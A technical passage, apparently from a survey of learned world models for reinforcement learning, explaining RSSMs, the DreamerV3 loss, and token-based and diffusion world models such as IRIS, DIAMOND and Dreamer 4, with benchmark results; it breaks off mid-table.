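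The embeddings contain much of what a planner needs. On Push-T, a linear readout recovered the block's position with a correlation of 0.986 and its angle with 0.902. A decoder trained afterwards, only for viewing, could redraw the scene, but over a predicted rollout it lost finer details such as the angle of a robot's gripper. Prediction error rose sharply when an object teleported, but not significantly when it changed colour. This insensitivity to colour is harmless when pushing a block, but it could be a problem if colour marked the target.

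LeWorldModel is used only for planning, whereas *JEDI* (Lim, Shah and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy in imagined rollouts. It builds on DIAMOND, a world model that generates each frame by diffusion, starting from random noise and removing it in steps. JEDI instead generates an embedding of 1,024 numbers, compared with 12,288 for the frame, and uses the denoising error to train the encoder as well. To limit collapse, Lim and colleagues treat the next frame's embedding as a fixed target, so that training can't reduce the error by moving the target towards the prediction. They train the encoder more slowly, at 0.3 times the denoiser's learning rate. The embedding also has to support predictions of reward and the end of the game, which a constant embedding could not do.

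Their main test was Atari 100K, a set of 26 games with about two hours of play allowed for each. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1, JEDI averaged 1.450 and DIAMOND 1.459. JEDI took 38 hours per game on an A100 GPU, compared with 98 for DIAMOND, and used 43% less memory. The averages are similar, but JEDI gained most on games where DIAMOND scored close to zero and lost ground where DIAMOND was already strong. The comparison slightly favors JEDI because Lim and colleagues report the better of two batch sizes for each game. JEDI is faster than pixel diffusion but still much slower than DreamerV3, which they list at 12 hours on an older V100.

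In a further test on five games, a separately trained variational autoencoder gave the worst codes of all the versions. Adding a reconstruction signal to JEDI's own encoder slightly lowered its scores.

### Keeping only what predicts reward and value

Value equivalence goes further and makes the task alone determine what the code keeps. For a given set of policies and value functions *v*, a model is value-equivalent to the real environment if both give the same expected *r* + γ*v*(*s'*) for every policy and value function in the set, where *s'* is the next state. The model's other predictions can be wrong. An early example is MuZero, a DeepMind agent that learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. During training, MuZero ran its model along recorded sequences of actions and learned to predict rewards, values and the search's preferred actions. The loss did not require the hidden state to resemble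 the screen.

In principle this solves the two-pixel problem, because a fireball about to hit the player changes the value a lot and the leaves don't change it at all. But reward provides little training signal, and early value estimates describe a policy that plays badly. A code that suffices for those estimates may omit things a better policy would need. The code may also have to change if the designer changes the reward.

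Burchi and Timofte's *MuDreamer* (2024) applies a similar idea to Dreamer. It learns its code by predicting reward, value, whether the episode continues, and which action the agent has just taken. Predicting the action helps when rewards are rare, but only if the action has a visible effect.

### Agents trained without reconstruction

On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues blocked either the reward and value gradients or the reconstruction gradients from shaping DreamerV3's code. The agent's performance depended mainly on the reconstruction gradients. This is strong evidence against relying on reward and value alone in this design, but it doesn't show that a dense training signal has to come from reconstructing pixels.

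*Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) tested that directly by replacing DreamerV3's reconstruction loss with prediction of the next embedding. The test used Crafter, a simpler game similar to *Minecraft* whose score gives extra weight to rare achievements.

| What shapes the code | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction (DreamerV3) | 14.5 ± 1.6% |
| Next embedding (Dreamer-CDP) | 16.2 ± 2.1% |
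| Next embedding, no reward gradients | 12.7 ± 1.6% |
| Reward, value and action (MuDreamer) | 7.3 ± 2.6% |
| Neither reconstruction nor next embedding | 3.2 ± 1.2% |

The top two rows are best treated as tied, because the gap between them is not statistically significant and Dreamer-CDP collected less total reward (9.8 versus 11.7). The bottom row shows how much the agent needs one of the two dense signals. MuDreamer's low score may be specific to Crafter, where Hauri and Zenke consider the action signal weak. They note that MuDreamer performed about as well as Dreamer on Atari and simulated control, and better when the background was natural video.

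Small objects are a harder test for a decoder. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, shrank the important objects in five tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control problems. In one of them, the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup, and the ball was a twelfth of its usual size. R2-Dreamer has no decoder. It computes the correlations *C_ij* between features of the latent state and features of the current frame's embedding, and minimises

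Σ_i (1 − C_ii)² + α Σ_{i≠j} C_ij²

The first sum makes each latent feature track its counterpart in the embedding, which a constant feature can't do. The second discourages features from duplicating one another. R2-Dreamer clearly beat DreamerV3 on the shrunken tasks and did about as well on the 20 standard ones. R2-Dreamer trained in 4.4 hours, compared with 7.0 for the same group's version of DreamerV3 and 6.6 for Hafner's own code. Many decoder-free agents avoid collapse by randomly shifting the images, but adding this to R2-Dreamer made it worse on small objects.

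Morihira and colleagues left moving backgrounds to future work. Li tested them on three control tasks, using an early version of Dreamer. Given the current state and the actions in between, her contrastive agent must distinguish patches of the true future frame from patches of other frames, which it could do only by chance if its code had collapsed. With plain backgrounds, the agent eventually matched ordinary Dreamer. With coloured balls bouncing behind the body, it matched or beat Dreamer on two of the three tasks. With real video clips in the background, it beat Dreamer on all three, and Dreamer made little progress on any of them.

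However, Li's third agent, which also had no decoder, failed on every task once the balls appeared. It was trained to predict future embeddings produced by a slowly updated copy of its encoder. Li suspects that it met this objective by encoding the motion of the balls. Bouncing balls are easy to predict, so a prediction objective gives no reason to discard them. Without a decoder, the code no longer has to include the background, but only the reward indicates whether the background matters. The experiment was small, with three runs per setting.

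Performance also depends on which frame the code has to match. In *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to predict the next embedding. On four first-person maze tasks that require memory, it beat both DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer, which matches only the current embedding. When they trained their agent to match the current embedding instead, nearly all of the gain disappeared. All the agents had 12 million parameters, while the largest DreamerV3 has 400 million, so the ranking might differ at larger sizes.

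### Why keep a decoder

Reconstruction still has advantages. A decoder can't reconstruct varied frames from an empty code, so complete collapse is less of a risk. Every frame provides a detailed error signal, even before the agent has received any reward, and the code may keep details that become useful only when the task changes. A decoder also lets people see what the model predicts. In robotics, a vision-language model can label the predicted video as a success or failure, which supplies a reward when no one has written a reward function.

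Reconstructing frames takes compute and model capacity, and accurate images don't guarantee a useful model. In *Reconstruction or Semantics?*, Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues (2026) trained robot world models on the codes of six encoders and found that visual fidelity alone was a poor basis for choosing an encoder. They favour encoders pretrained to represent what an image contains over those trained to reconstruct it.

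The two kinds of objective can also work together. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) built a toy environment in which each observation has two numbers that respond to actions and 100 numbers of fresh noise. Reconstruction alone recovered the two useful numbers only when the code was almost as large as the observation, because it weighted all 102 numbers equally. A contrastive loss alone captured the useful numbers and lost nearly everything else. With both losses and a code of 100 numbers, reconstruction was nearly as good as before and the error in predicting the next code was almost 50 times lower.

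They then applied the idea to videos of robot arms, and also gave the decoder an earlier frame so the code did not have to repeat the unchanging parts of the scene. With the same training budget, the resulting world models had 15% to 24% lower image errors on unfamiliar scenes and long rollouts, and needed a fifth as many sampling steps to match the standard model's quality. Most of the objectives that Scardecchia and Yang added to reconstruction helped, especially predicting the next code, but predicting the next frame's pixels made almost no difference.

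## Recurrent models that predict in a compressed state

Ha and Schmidhuber trained their encoder before their memory network, so its encoding could not adapt to what the memory network could predict. In a recurrent state-space model (RSSM), the two are trained together. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced the RSSM for PlaNet, an agent that uses the model to plan every action. The first three Dreamer agents kept the RSSM and replaced the planner with a policy trained on imagined rollouts.

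### A state with two parts

The latent state of an RSSM consists of two vectors. The first, *h_t*, is the hidden state of a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent network similar to an LSTM. It is deterministic, so the same earlier codes and actions always give the same *h_t*. The second, *z_t*, is a code for the current frame, sampled from a probability distribution. PlaNet used 200 numbers for *h_t* and 30 for *z_t*.

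The deterministic part serves as memory. In one of PlaNet's test tasks, the agent has to swing up a pole on a cart that can move out of the camera's view, so the model has to retain the cart's position while the cart is hidden. If the model drew its whole state at random at each step, each step would add some noise to the stored position. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per step adds up to a standard deviation of about 0.7 after 50 steps. In theory the model could learn to set this noise to zero, but Hafner and colleagues point out that training may not find that solution.

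The stochastic part lets the model represent several possible futures. A deterministic model predicts only one future for a given state and plan, even if a monster in a game sometimes shoots and sometimes doesn't. Its errors are also the same every time, which makes them easier for a planner to exploit.

Hafner and colleagues compared the RSSM with purely deterministic and stochastic models on six simulated control tasks, using only camera images. The deterministic and stochastic parts both helped on every task, and without the stochastic part the agent did not learn at all. They suggest that the stochastic part may help because the agent can't observe the full initial state, which makes the tasks look random even where the physics is not. They also suggest that the noise may favour plans that still work when something goes slightly wrong. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

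PlaNet's planner draws 1,000 sequences of 12 actions, scores each by its predicted reward without decoding any images, and draws new sequences around the best 100, for ten rounds. After 1,000 episodes, PlaNet scored 951 on a walking task, close to the 968 that the model-free algorithm D4PG reached after 100,000. Hafner and colleagues also ran the planner with the true simulator in place of the learned model, and found that the effect of model errors depended heavily on the task. The simulator raised the score from 821 to 850 on the cart task and from 700 to 825 on a task of spinning an object with a finger, but made almost no difference on a running task, where the score went from 662 to 656.

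### The six parts

DreamerV3 extends the model slightly. In the equations below, a hat marks a prediction, and *c_t* is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it has ended. The reward *r_t* arrives with frame *o_t*, so it follows action *a_{t−1}*.

| Part | Equation |
|---|---|
| Sequence model | h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) |
| Encoder | z_t ~ q(z_t \| h_t, o_t) |
| Dynamics predictor | ẑ_t ~ p(ẑ_t \| h_t) |
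| Reward predictor | r̂_t ~ p(r̂_t \| h_t, z_t) |
| Continuation predictor | ĉ_t ~ p(ĉ_t \| h_t, z_t) |
| Decoder | ô_t ~ p(ô_t \| h_t, z_t) |

The frame *o_t* enters only through the encoder, and *h_t* receives information about earlier frames only through their sampled codes. Hafner and colleagues designed PlaNet this way because, if the sequence model received frames directly, the decoder could reconstruct them from *h_t* and the code could end up containing no information. The dynamics predictor would then have nothing useful to predict.

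The encoder also receives *h_t*, so the code can leave out anything *h_t* already contains. Together the two vectors can represent how fast a fireball is moving, which one frame can't show. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) finds that joint-embedding models fail to capture velocity when they use the embedding of a single frame as their state. It notes that recurrent state-space models had avoided this problem years earlier.

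DreamerV3's default version, with 200 million parameters, has 8,192 numbers in *h_t*. A matrix connecting all of them to one another would need 67 million weights. DreamerV3 instead divides them into eight blocks of 1,024, which need only 8.4 million weights in total, and mixes information between blocks through the GRU's input.

### One time step with the frame and without it

Suppose that in the fireball game the player has just stepped left and a monster may be about to shoot. During training, the recording contains the next frame, and the model processes the step as follows:

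1. The sequence model combines *h_{t−1}*, *z_{t−1}* and the recorded action into *h_t*.
2. The dynamics predictor gives a distribution *p* over the next code, using only *h_t*. It might give a new fireball a probability of 0.1.
3. The encoder receives the frame as well, which does show a fireball, and gives a distribution *q* that puts nearly all its weight on "fireball". The program draws *z_t* from *q*.
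4. The decoder, reward predictor and continuation predictor make their predictions from *h_t* and *z_t*, and the loss compares these with the recording.
5. The loss also compares *p* with *q*, to correct the prediction made in step 2.

Papers usually call *p* the prior and *q* the posterior.

In an imagined rollout there is no frame, so the encoder has no role:

1. The policy chooses an action from *h_{t−1}* and *z_{t−1}*, and the sequence model computes *h_t* as before.
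2. The dynamics predictor gives its distribution *p*, and the program draws *ẑ_t* from it. A fireball appears in about one out of ten such rollouts.
3. The reward and continuation predictors use *ẑ_t* in place of *z_t*.
4. The drawn code becomes part of the input to the next step, whether or not a real monster would have fired.

Like the 2018 memory network, the model trains on codes from real frames but has to run on its own predictions. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an RSSM to predict where a finished agent will fail, and addresses this mismatch between training and use with latent overshooting, a technique from the PlaNet paper. The model predicts several steps ahead without frames, and the loss compares its prediction with the encoder's code for the later frame. Hafner and colleagues found that this helped several dynamics models, but the final version of PlaNet did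 not need it.

### The DreamerV3 loss

Hafner and colleagues train all six parts of DreamerV3 with one loss, summed over the time steps of each recorded sequence:

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep

L_pred = −ln p(o_t | h_t, z_t) − ln p(r_t | h_t, z_t) − ln p(c_t | h_t, z_t)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[ sg(q) ‖ p ])

L_rep = max(1, KL[ q ‖ sg(p) ])

The prediction term has weight 1 and covers the frame, the reward and whether the episode continues. The dynamics and representation terms contain the same KL divergence and always have the same value. They differ in where they apply the stop-gradient operator, sg, which makes training treat a quantity as fixed. The dynamics term holds the code fixed and adjusts the prediction, and the representation term does the reverse.

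For a code variable with a few categories, the divergence is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_i q_i ln(q_i / p_i)

Take a variable with two categories, "no new fireball" and "new fireball". Suppose that the encoder gives the correct category a probability of 0.99 once it has the frame, and that a fireball appears in one of ten situations that look the same beforehand. The table compares three predictions:

| Predicted chance of a fireball | KL if none appears | KL if one appears | Average |
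|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 4.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.10 | 0.07 | 2.22 | 0.29 |
| 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The average is lowest when the predicted chance is close to the true frequency. It can't fall to zero, because no predictor can determine beforehand whether this monster will fire.

The encoder, however, can bring the divergence down to zero by discarding information. If it gives "new fireball" a probability of 0.1 whatever the frame shows, prediction becomes perfect, but the code no longer contains the fireball. With one KL term and no stopped gradients, training can reduce the divergence by improving the predictor or by emptying the code, and emptying the code is an easy way to do it early on, when the predictor is still poor. DreamerV2 introduced KL balancing, which splits the term in two and weights the parts differently to favour better predictions. *LUMOS* (2025), which builds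 a robot world model on DreamerV2, explains that the predictor should change faster because the encoder's distribution contains more information.

The representation term strips out unpredictable detail and also makes sampling faster. The dynamics predictor draws each variable in the code separately, which works only if the code is simple enough for the separate draws to be consistent with one another.

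The floor of 1 nat, called free bits, also protects against empty codes, because neither KL term has a gradient below it. PlaNet already had a floor of 3 nats on its single KL term. DreamerV3 combined the floor with KL balancing, as *VIGOR* (2026) explains.

The floor also leaves some errors uncorrected. If the fireball variable were the whole code, predicting a fireball with probability 0.5 would give a loss of only 0.64 nats, whether or not one appeared. That is below the one-nat floor, so the predictor would never learn that fireballs are rare. In practice the code has many variables, and *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) notes that the floor applies to their sum, so the model gets one free nat per step for the entire code rather than one for each variable.

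The right weights also depend on the size of the code, because the divergence is summed over the code's variables. *DreamFormer* (2026), a transformer world model for robot arms, doubled the number of categorical variables to 64. With twice as many variables contributing to the penalty and the coefficients unchanged, the code was more prone to collapse. To counter this, *DreamFormer* started training with the dynamics term weighted about ten times as heavily as the representation term, then settled at a ratio of four to one.

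The 1% uniform mixture limits spikes in the KL divergence. Without it, the divergence would be about 20 nats if the predictor assigned a fireball a probability of one in a billion and a fireball appeared. With the mixture and two categories, every probability is at least 0.005, so the divergence can't exceed about 5.2 nats.

### Symlog and two-hot targets

One game may give a reward of 1 for success and another a reward of 1,000. If the network predicts 0, the squared error is 1 in the first game and 1,000,000 in the second, which can make training diverge. Dividing rewards by a running average would help, but the targets would then shift during training. DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with a fixed function instead:

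symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1), with the inverse symexp(x) = sign(x) (e^|x| − 1)

The symlog function turns 1 into 0.69, 1,000 into 6.91 and −1,000 into −6.91, and hardly changes numbers near zero. If a model predicts 0 for a reward of 1,000, symlog reduces the squared error from 1,000,000 to about 48. DreamerV3 also applies symlog to observations that are lists of numbers, such as joint positions or the contents of an inventory.

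Symlog with a squared error gives poor predictions when the reward is random. Suppose an action earns 0 or 1,000 with equal chance. The network learns the average of the transformed values, (0 + 6.91)/2 = 3.45, and symexp turns this back into about 31, while the true average is 500.

For rewards and values, DreamerV3 therefore predicts probabilities over a fixed set of bins, spaced by symexp between −20 and 20. For simplicity, take one bin for each whole number, which puts bins at 0, 1.72, 6.39, 19.1 and so on. A reward of 5 falls between 1.72 and 6.39. Its two-hot target has a weight of 0.30 on the lower bin, 0.70 on the upper one and 0 elsewhere:

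0.30 × 1.72 + 0.70 × 6.39 ≈ 5

The network trains on this target with cross-entropy, and its prediction is the average of the bins weighted by their probabilities. For the random reward, the probability is split evenly between 0 and the bins around 1,000, so the prediction is 500. The size of the gradient depends on the probabilities, not the bins' values, so a reward of 1,000 disturbs training no more than a reward of 1.

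Hafner and colleagues also initialize the output weights of these predictors to zero. All the bins then have equal probability, and the positive and negative ones cancel to give a prediction of 0. Random initial weights could produce large imaginary rewards, which delayed learning.

### Testing the parts separately

Hafner and colleagues removed these techniques one at a time on 14 tasks. The KL objective mattered most on average, followed by a method for scaling returns when training the policy and then two-hot prediction. Each technique was critical on some tasks and made little difference on others, so a test on only a few tasks could easily miss its value.

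Later work has kept the recurrent model but varied the decoder. Morihira and colleagues removed the decoder but kept DreamerV3's KL terms and their weights, so those terms do not depend on reconstructing images. DreamerV3 trains its decoder on *z_t*, which the encoder computes from the same frame the decoder must reconstruct. Peng and colleagues instead give their decoder the predicted code *ẑ_t*, so that image errors also train the dynamics predictor.

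Decoding from the prediction, on its own, raised the average score on six Atari games from 1.90 to 1.95, where 1 is human level. Adding event prediction, which trains the model to predict which pixels will change, raised it to 2.50. On four control tasks, the full method's score fell from 737 to 520 when its decoder was switched back to ordinary reconstruction. Decoding from the prediction may help mainly in combination with event prediction, but it was not tested alone on the control tasks, so the larger effect there may instead reflect differences between the benchmarks.

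### Limits of the recurrent design

The recurrent model has to process a recording in order. DreamerV3 trains on sequences of 64 steps, and it can't compute *h_64* before *h_63*. The encoder also has to run in order, because it needs *h_t* to produce the code. A GPU can process many sequences in parallel, but not the steps within one sequence. Some later agents in the Dreamer family therefore replace the GRU. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares DreamerV3 with two of them. TWISTER uses a transformer, and R2I uses a structured state-space model, a recurrent design that can process a whole sequence in parallel during training.

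A second limit is the narrow range of scenes that these models usually learn. One PlaNet agent learned all six control tasks, which had simple, fixed visuals, without being told which one it faced, though it learned more slowly than separate agents. In tests by Peng and colleagues, DreamerV3 averaged 876 on six control tasks with their normal appearance and 456 when the colours were randomised. *VIGOR* points out that the KL terms compare the code and the prediction for the same image, so they don't train the model to assign a recoloured image the same code. Recurrence is probably not the main cause of the drop, because the recurrent agent that Peng and colleagues trained with event prediction fell only from 870 to 750.

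In the Dreamer 4 paper, Hafner and colleagues argue that the problem goes beyond colours. They call the earlier models fast and accurate in "narrow environments" but say the architecture can't fit the variety of real-world video. DreamerV3 improved steadily as it grew from 12 million to 400 million parameters, but that test covered only Crafter and one 3D task, so it provides little evidence about varied video. The Dreamer 4 experiments compare the new model with other video models and with agents that imitate recorded play, but not with a large RSSM trained on the same recordings, so they also leave open whether a large RSSM could fit such video. Dreamer 4 keeps the two-hot predictors and replaces the recurrent model with a transformer of 1.6 billion parameters.

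## Transformer and diffusion models that generate future frames

A recurrent model compresses earlier frames and actions into one hidden state. A transformer keeps them in its input and uses attention, a weighted average over earlier positions in the sequence, to draw on the ones that help with the next prediction. Because a recording already contains all its frames, a transformer can learn from every step in parallel. An imagined rollout still has to run in order, and each frame can take several passes through a large network. The number of passes depends on whether the model generates a frame by sampling discrete tokens or by removing noise.

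### Frames as sequences of tokens

IRIS is an early agent that trains in a token-based world model. As Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret (2022), in *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models*, describe it, a tokenizer with a learned codebook first turns each frame into K tokens. A recording then becomes one long sequence:

z_1^1, …, z_1^K, a_1, z_2^1, …, z_2^K, a_2, …

Here z_t^k is token *k* of frame *t*, and *a_t* is the action. The transformer learns to predict each token from everything before it:

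p( z_{t+1}^k | z_{≤t}, a_{≤t}, z_{t+1}^{<k} )

The last term stands for the tokens the model has already chosen for the new frame, and it keeps the frame consistent. If a fireball lies across two patches and the first token shows its left half, the model can make the right half more likely in the next patch. DreamerV3 can't make this adjustment because it samples the parts of its code independently.

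The transformer also predicts the reward and whether the game ends, and a decoder turns the tokens into the picture that the policy receives. In *KungFuMaster*, rollouts from the same starting frame contained different numbers and types of opponents. In *Pong*, the model reproduced a recorded rally pixel for pixel when given the recorded actions. IRIS averaged 1.046 on Atari 100K, where a human scores 1, and beat human players on 10 of the 26 games. It had trouble with games where small details matter. Micheli and colleagues found that using more tokens per frame improved performance, but each extra token adds another transformer pass and makes the sequence longer.

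Later designs reduced this computation. *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024) uses tokens that encode what has changed since the previous frame. *Improving Token-Based World Models with Parallel Observation Prediction* (2024) predicts all the tokens of a frame at once. The model first summarises the past, then processes K learned placeholders in a single pass, and each placeholder's output gives the probabilities for one token. Imagined rollouts ran 15.4 times faster than in earlier token-based models, and training took less than 12 hours. However, the model samples each token independently of the others in the frame, so the two halves of a fireball may not match.

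Simulus builds on this parallel design. Cohen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulus*, gave it separate tokenizers for images, lists of numbers, categories and grid maps, and combined several known improvements. One is a bonus reward for reaching situations that the model doesn't yet understand. Four prediction heads learn from different parts of the data, and the bonus measures how much their predictions *p_1* to *p_4* disagree:

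δ = H( (p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + p_4) / 4 ) − ( H(p_1) + H(p_2) + H(p_3) + H(p_4) ) / 4

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If all four heads give a fireball a probability of 0.1, δ is zero because their predictions are the same, even though the event is uncertain. If two heads give it a probability of 1 and two give it 0, δ is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Rewarding raw prediction error, as Schmidhuber proposed in 1990, would also attract the agent to events that are just random. The model adds the bonus to the reward in imagined rollouts, so the policy learns to seek out places where the heads disagree without having to practice in the real environment.

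Simulus beat human players on 13 Atari games and was the first agent without planning to reach a human-level median on Atari 100K. Cohen and colleagues removed its components one at a time on eight Atari games and eight control tasks, and found that removing the exploration bonus hurt performance most. This is somewhat surprising because agents get only 100,000 real steps per game, and exploring to improve the world model can waste them. The benefit may be smaller on average across Atari games, since this test used games where performance varied a lot.

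### Copying tokens from the previous frame

Token models sometimes duplicate an object, lose it or turn it into something else. Suppose a fireball is moving, and the transformer gives it a probability of 0.6 at one position and 0.4 at the next. If the program samples the two positions independently, the frame has two fireballs in 24% of cases and none in another 24%.

Kim, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models*, address this by letting the program copy tokens from the previous frame. Their method leaves the transformer and its training unchanged. For each position *j* in the new frame, it scores copying the old token *u_i* from position *i* against generating a new one:

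copy: p_j(u_i) − c_d D(i, j)

generate: max_k p_j(k) − c_w

Here *p_j* is the transformer's distribution for position *j*, *D* limits how far a token can move, and *c_d* and *c_w* are constant penalties. A solver then searches for the highest-scoring assignment in which every new position gets exactly one token and each old token is copied at most once. In the example, the best assignment copies the fireball to the position where it has probability 0.6 and a wall token to the other, which leaves exactly one fireball.

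Kim and colleagues tested this on Craftax-classic, a fast version of Crafter. With the same transformer and settings, adding the copying step raised the return from 68.6% to 72.5% of the maximum, and the score, which emphasises rare achievements, from 27.2% to 35.6%. IRIS had reached a return of 25.0% and a score of 6.7%. Human experts average a return of 65.0% and a score of 50.5%, so the agent collects more reward than they do but still misses many rare achievements.

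Craftax suits the method because its tiles move by whole squares. An object that moves by half a patch may need different tokens. The scoring rule could also suppress chance events. If a wall token has a probability of 0.9 and a new fireball 0.1, copying the wall always scores higher than generating a token, so the fireball might never appear. The Craftax scores suggest that this does little harm there, but it could matter more in a game where rare events kill the player.

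### Recovering a frame from noise

A diffusion model avoids the codebook altogether. DIAMOND, an agent from Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion for World Modeling*, generates the pixels of the next frame directly. In training, the program adds noise to the recorded next frame, and a network learns to recover the original:

L = ‖ D_θ( x_{t+1} + σε, σ, x_{≤t}, a_{≤t} ) − x_{t+1} ‖²

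Here *x_{t+1}* is the next frame, ε is Gaussian noise, σ is its strength and D_θ is the denoising network. In practice the network receives the last four frames and actions. To generate a frame, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves part of the way towards the network's current estimate of the clean frame.

Using several denoising steps matters because a single step can only predict the average of the possible frames. In *Boxing*, one-step generation blurred the opponent, whose movements are unpredictable, but drew the agent's own boxer sharply because the model was given its action. With several steps (DIAMOND uses three), the first prediction is still blurred, but the remaining noise shifts it slightly towards one outcome, which later steps sharpen.

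So few steps work only with a suitable training target. Earlier diffusion models usually predicted the noise. When the input is nearly all noise, a network can do that well by copying its input, which gives no information about the frame. DIAMOND's network instead predicts, up to a scale,

x_{t+1} − c_skip (x_{t+1} + σε), where c_skip = 0.25 / (0.25 + σ²)

At σ = 5, c_skip is about 0.01 and the target is almost exactly the clean frame. At σ = 0.05, c_skip is about 0.99 and the target is mostly the noise. In a test on *Breakout* with ten or fewer denoising steps per frame, rollouts from a noise-predicting model soon became unstable, while rollouts from DIAMOND's version stayed stable for 1,000 frames.

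Alonso and colleagues argue that visual details matter for control. They trained IRIS and DIAMOND on the same recordings of expert play and compared the frames the two models generated. In *Asterix*, IRIS turned an enemy into a reward and back again in successive frames. The change affected only a few pixels, but it matters because an agent has to avoid enemies and collect rewards. IRIS also generated inconsistent bricks in *Breakout* and inconsistent rewards in *Road Runner*. DIAMOND showed none of these errors, and its agent scored higher on all three games: 3,699 against 854 on *Asterix*, 133 against 84 on *Breakout*, and 20,673 against 9,615 on *Road Runner*.

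The two agents learn in similar ways, so the world model probably explains much of the difference. DIAMOND also had a higher average over all 26 games, but it did much worse than IRIS on some of them, such as *Demon Attack* (288 against 2,034) and *Battle Zone* (4,702 against 13,074). The scores support the argument in games that depend on small objects, but they don't show that pixels are better than tokens in general.

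Alonso and colleagues trained a larger version of DIAMOND, with 381 million parameters, on 87 hours of the shooter *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*, and people could play inside it at 10 frames per second. Because its memory covered only four frames, the model could generate a different weapon or part of the map when a player walked up to a wall. It also let players jump again in mid-air, which people had rarely tried in the recordings.

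### Dreamer 4: shortcut forcing

Dreamer 4 combines diffusion with a transformer that has a much longer memory. It denoises the codes from its frozen tokenizer rather than pixels. Hafner and colleagues start from flow matching, which mixes noise *x_0* and data *x_1* in a straight line:

x_τ = (1 − τ) x_0 + τ x_1

Here τ is the signal level, not the temperature of the 2018 system: 0 is pure noise and 1 is clean data. The network *f* learns the direction from noise to data, called the velocity, by minimising

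‖ f(x_τ, τ) − (x_1 − x_0) ‖²

Generation starts at τ = 0 and takes K steps of size d = 1/K:

x_{τ+d} = x_τ + d f(x_τ, τ)

Suppose one number in the code is 1 if a fireball appears and 0 if it doesn't, and the fireball appears one time in ten. Starting from pure noise *x_0*, the best velocity is 0.1 − *x_0*, so a single step always ends at 0.1, the average outcome. With many small steps, the number ends near 0 or 1, but each step needs a pass through the network.

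Shortcut models avoid this by also giving the network the step size *d*. At the smallest size it trains as above. For larger sizes, it learns to match two of its own half-size steps:

b′ = f(x_τ, τ, d/2)

x′ = x_τ + b′ d/2

b″ = f(x′, τ + d/2, d/2)

target = (b′ + b″) / 2

The model learns to match two steps of 1/64 with one step of 1/32, two of 1/32 with one of 1/16, and so on. Dreamer 4 generates each frame in four steps.

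Diffusion forcing extends the method to sequences by giving every frame in a training recording its own random signal level. The model denoises each frame and also uses it as context for later frames, so it trains on imperfect context like that in a rollout. During generation, Hafner and colleagues also mix a little noise into the past frames to make the model less sensitive to flaws in its earlier output. They give the signal level of this context as 0.1, but they also call the corruption slight, so 0.1 is presumably the share of noise.

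Their own main change is to have the network predict the clean code *ẑ_1* instead of the velocity. The velocity contains the noise *x_0*, so a network that predicts it has to produce fine random detail. Hafner and colleagues found that this causes subtle errors that build up over long videos. With *z_τ* as the noisy code and *z_1* as the clean one, the loss is

smallest step: ‖ ẑ_1 − z_1 ‖²

larger steps: (1 − τ)² ‖ (ẑ_1 − z_τ)/(1 − τ) − sg(b′ + b″)/2 ‖²

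The fraction converts the predicted code back into a velocity, sg again stops the gradient, and (1 − τ)² puts both lines on a similar scale. The loss is then multiplied by 0.9τ + 0.1, which gives the noisiest codes the least weight. At τ = 0 the input contains no information about the new frame, so the model can learn little beyond an average.

### Attention over space and time

Dreamer 4 represents each Minecraft frame with 256 spatial tokens, and its context covers 192 frames. If every token attended to the whole context, each would attend to 192 × 256 = 49,152 tokens. Dreamer 4 instead uses two types of layer. In a space layer, a token attends to the 256 tokens of its own frame. In a time layer, it attends to the tokens at the same position in up to 192 frames. Only one layer in four is a time layer, since the model turned out to need few of them. Groups of attention heads also share their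 stored keys and values, the data the model keeps about earlier frames, so it reads less from memory for each new frame.

Hafner and colleagues added their changes one at a time to a standard diffusion forcing transformer. They trained each version for 48 hours and used it to generate 1,024 20-second videos. The table lists each version's speed on one H100 GPU and its Fréchet video distance (FVD), which compares features of generated and real clips and is better when lower.

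| Change, added to all those above it | Frames per second | FVD |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, 64 sampling steps | 0.8 | 306 |
| 4 sampling steps | 9.1 | 875 |
| Shortcut training | 9.1 | 329 |
| Predict clean codes | 9.1 | 326 |
| Compute the loss on clean codes | 9.1 | 151 |
| Lower weight for noisy codes | 9.1 | 102 |
| Alternate short and long training sequences | 9.1 | 80 |
| Attention over time in every fourth layer only | 18.9 | 70 |
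| Shared keys and values | 23.2 | 71 |
| Time layers attend to one position only | 30.1 | 91 |
| Extra "register" tokens | 28.9 | 91 |
| 128 spatial tokens instead of 64 | 25.7 | 66 |
| 256 spatial tokens | 21.4 | 57 |

Shortcut training recovered nearly all the quality lost by cutting 64 sampling steps to four. Predicting clean codes instead of velocities made almost no difference until the loss was also computed on the clean codes. The velocity loss equals the clean-code loss divided by (1 − τ)², so at τ = 0.9 the same error has 100 times the weight. Much of the improvement may therefore come from giving less weight to tiny errors in nearly clean codes.

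Some of the later gains probably come from more training. Alternating short and long sequences cut the time per training step from 9.8 to 1.5 seconds, which allows about 115,000 steps in 48 hours instead of 18,000. Hafner and colleagues computed FVD on clips of 16 frames, less than a second of play, so it can miss a building that changes after the player looks away. FVD also doesn't measure whether the video matches the player's actions.

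### People playing inside the model

A more direct test of the model is whether a person can complete tasks in it. Hafner and colleagues gave a human player 16 Minecraft tasks, such as digging a pit, building a wall and riding a boat. The player used a mouse and keyboard, and the world model generated every frame.

| World model | Memory | Frames per second on one H100 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
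| Lucid-v1 | 1.0 s | 44 | 0 of 16 |
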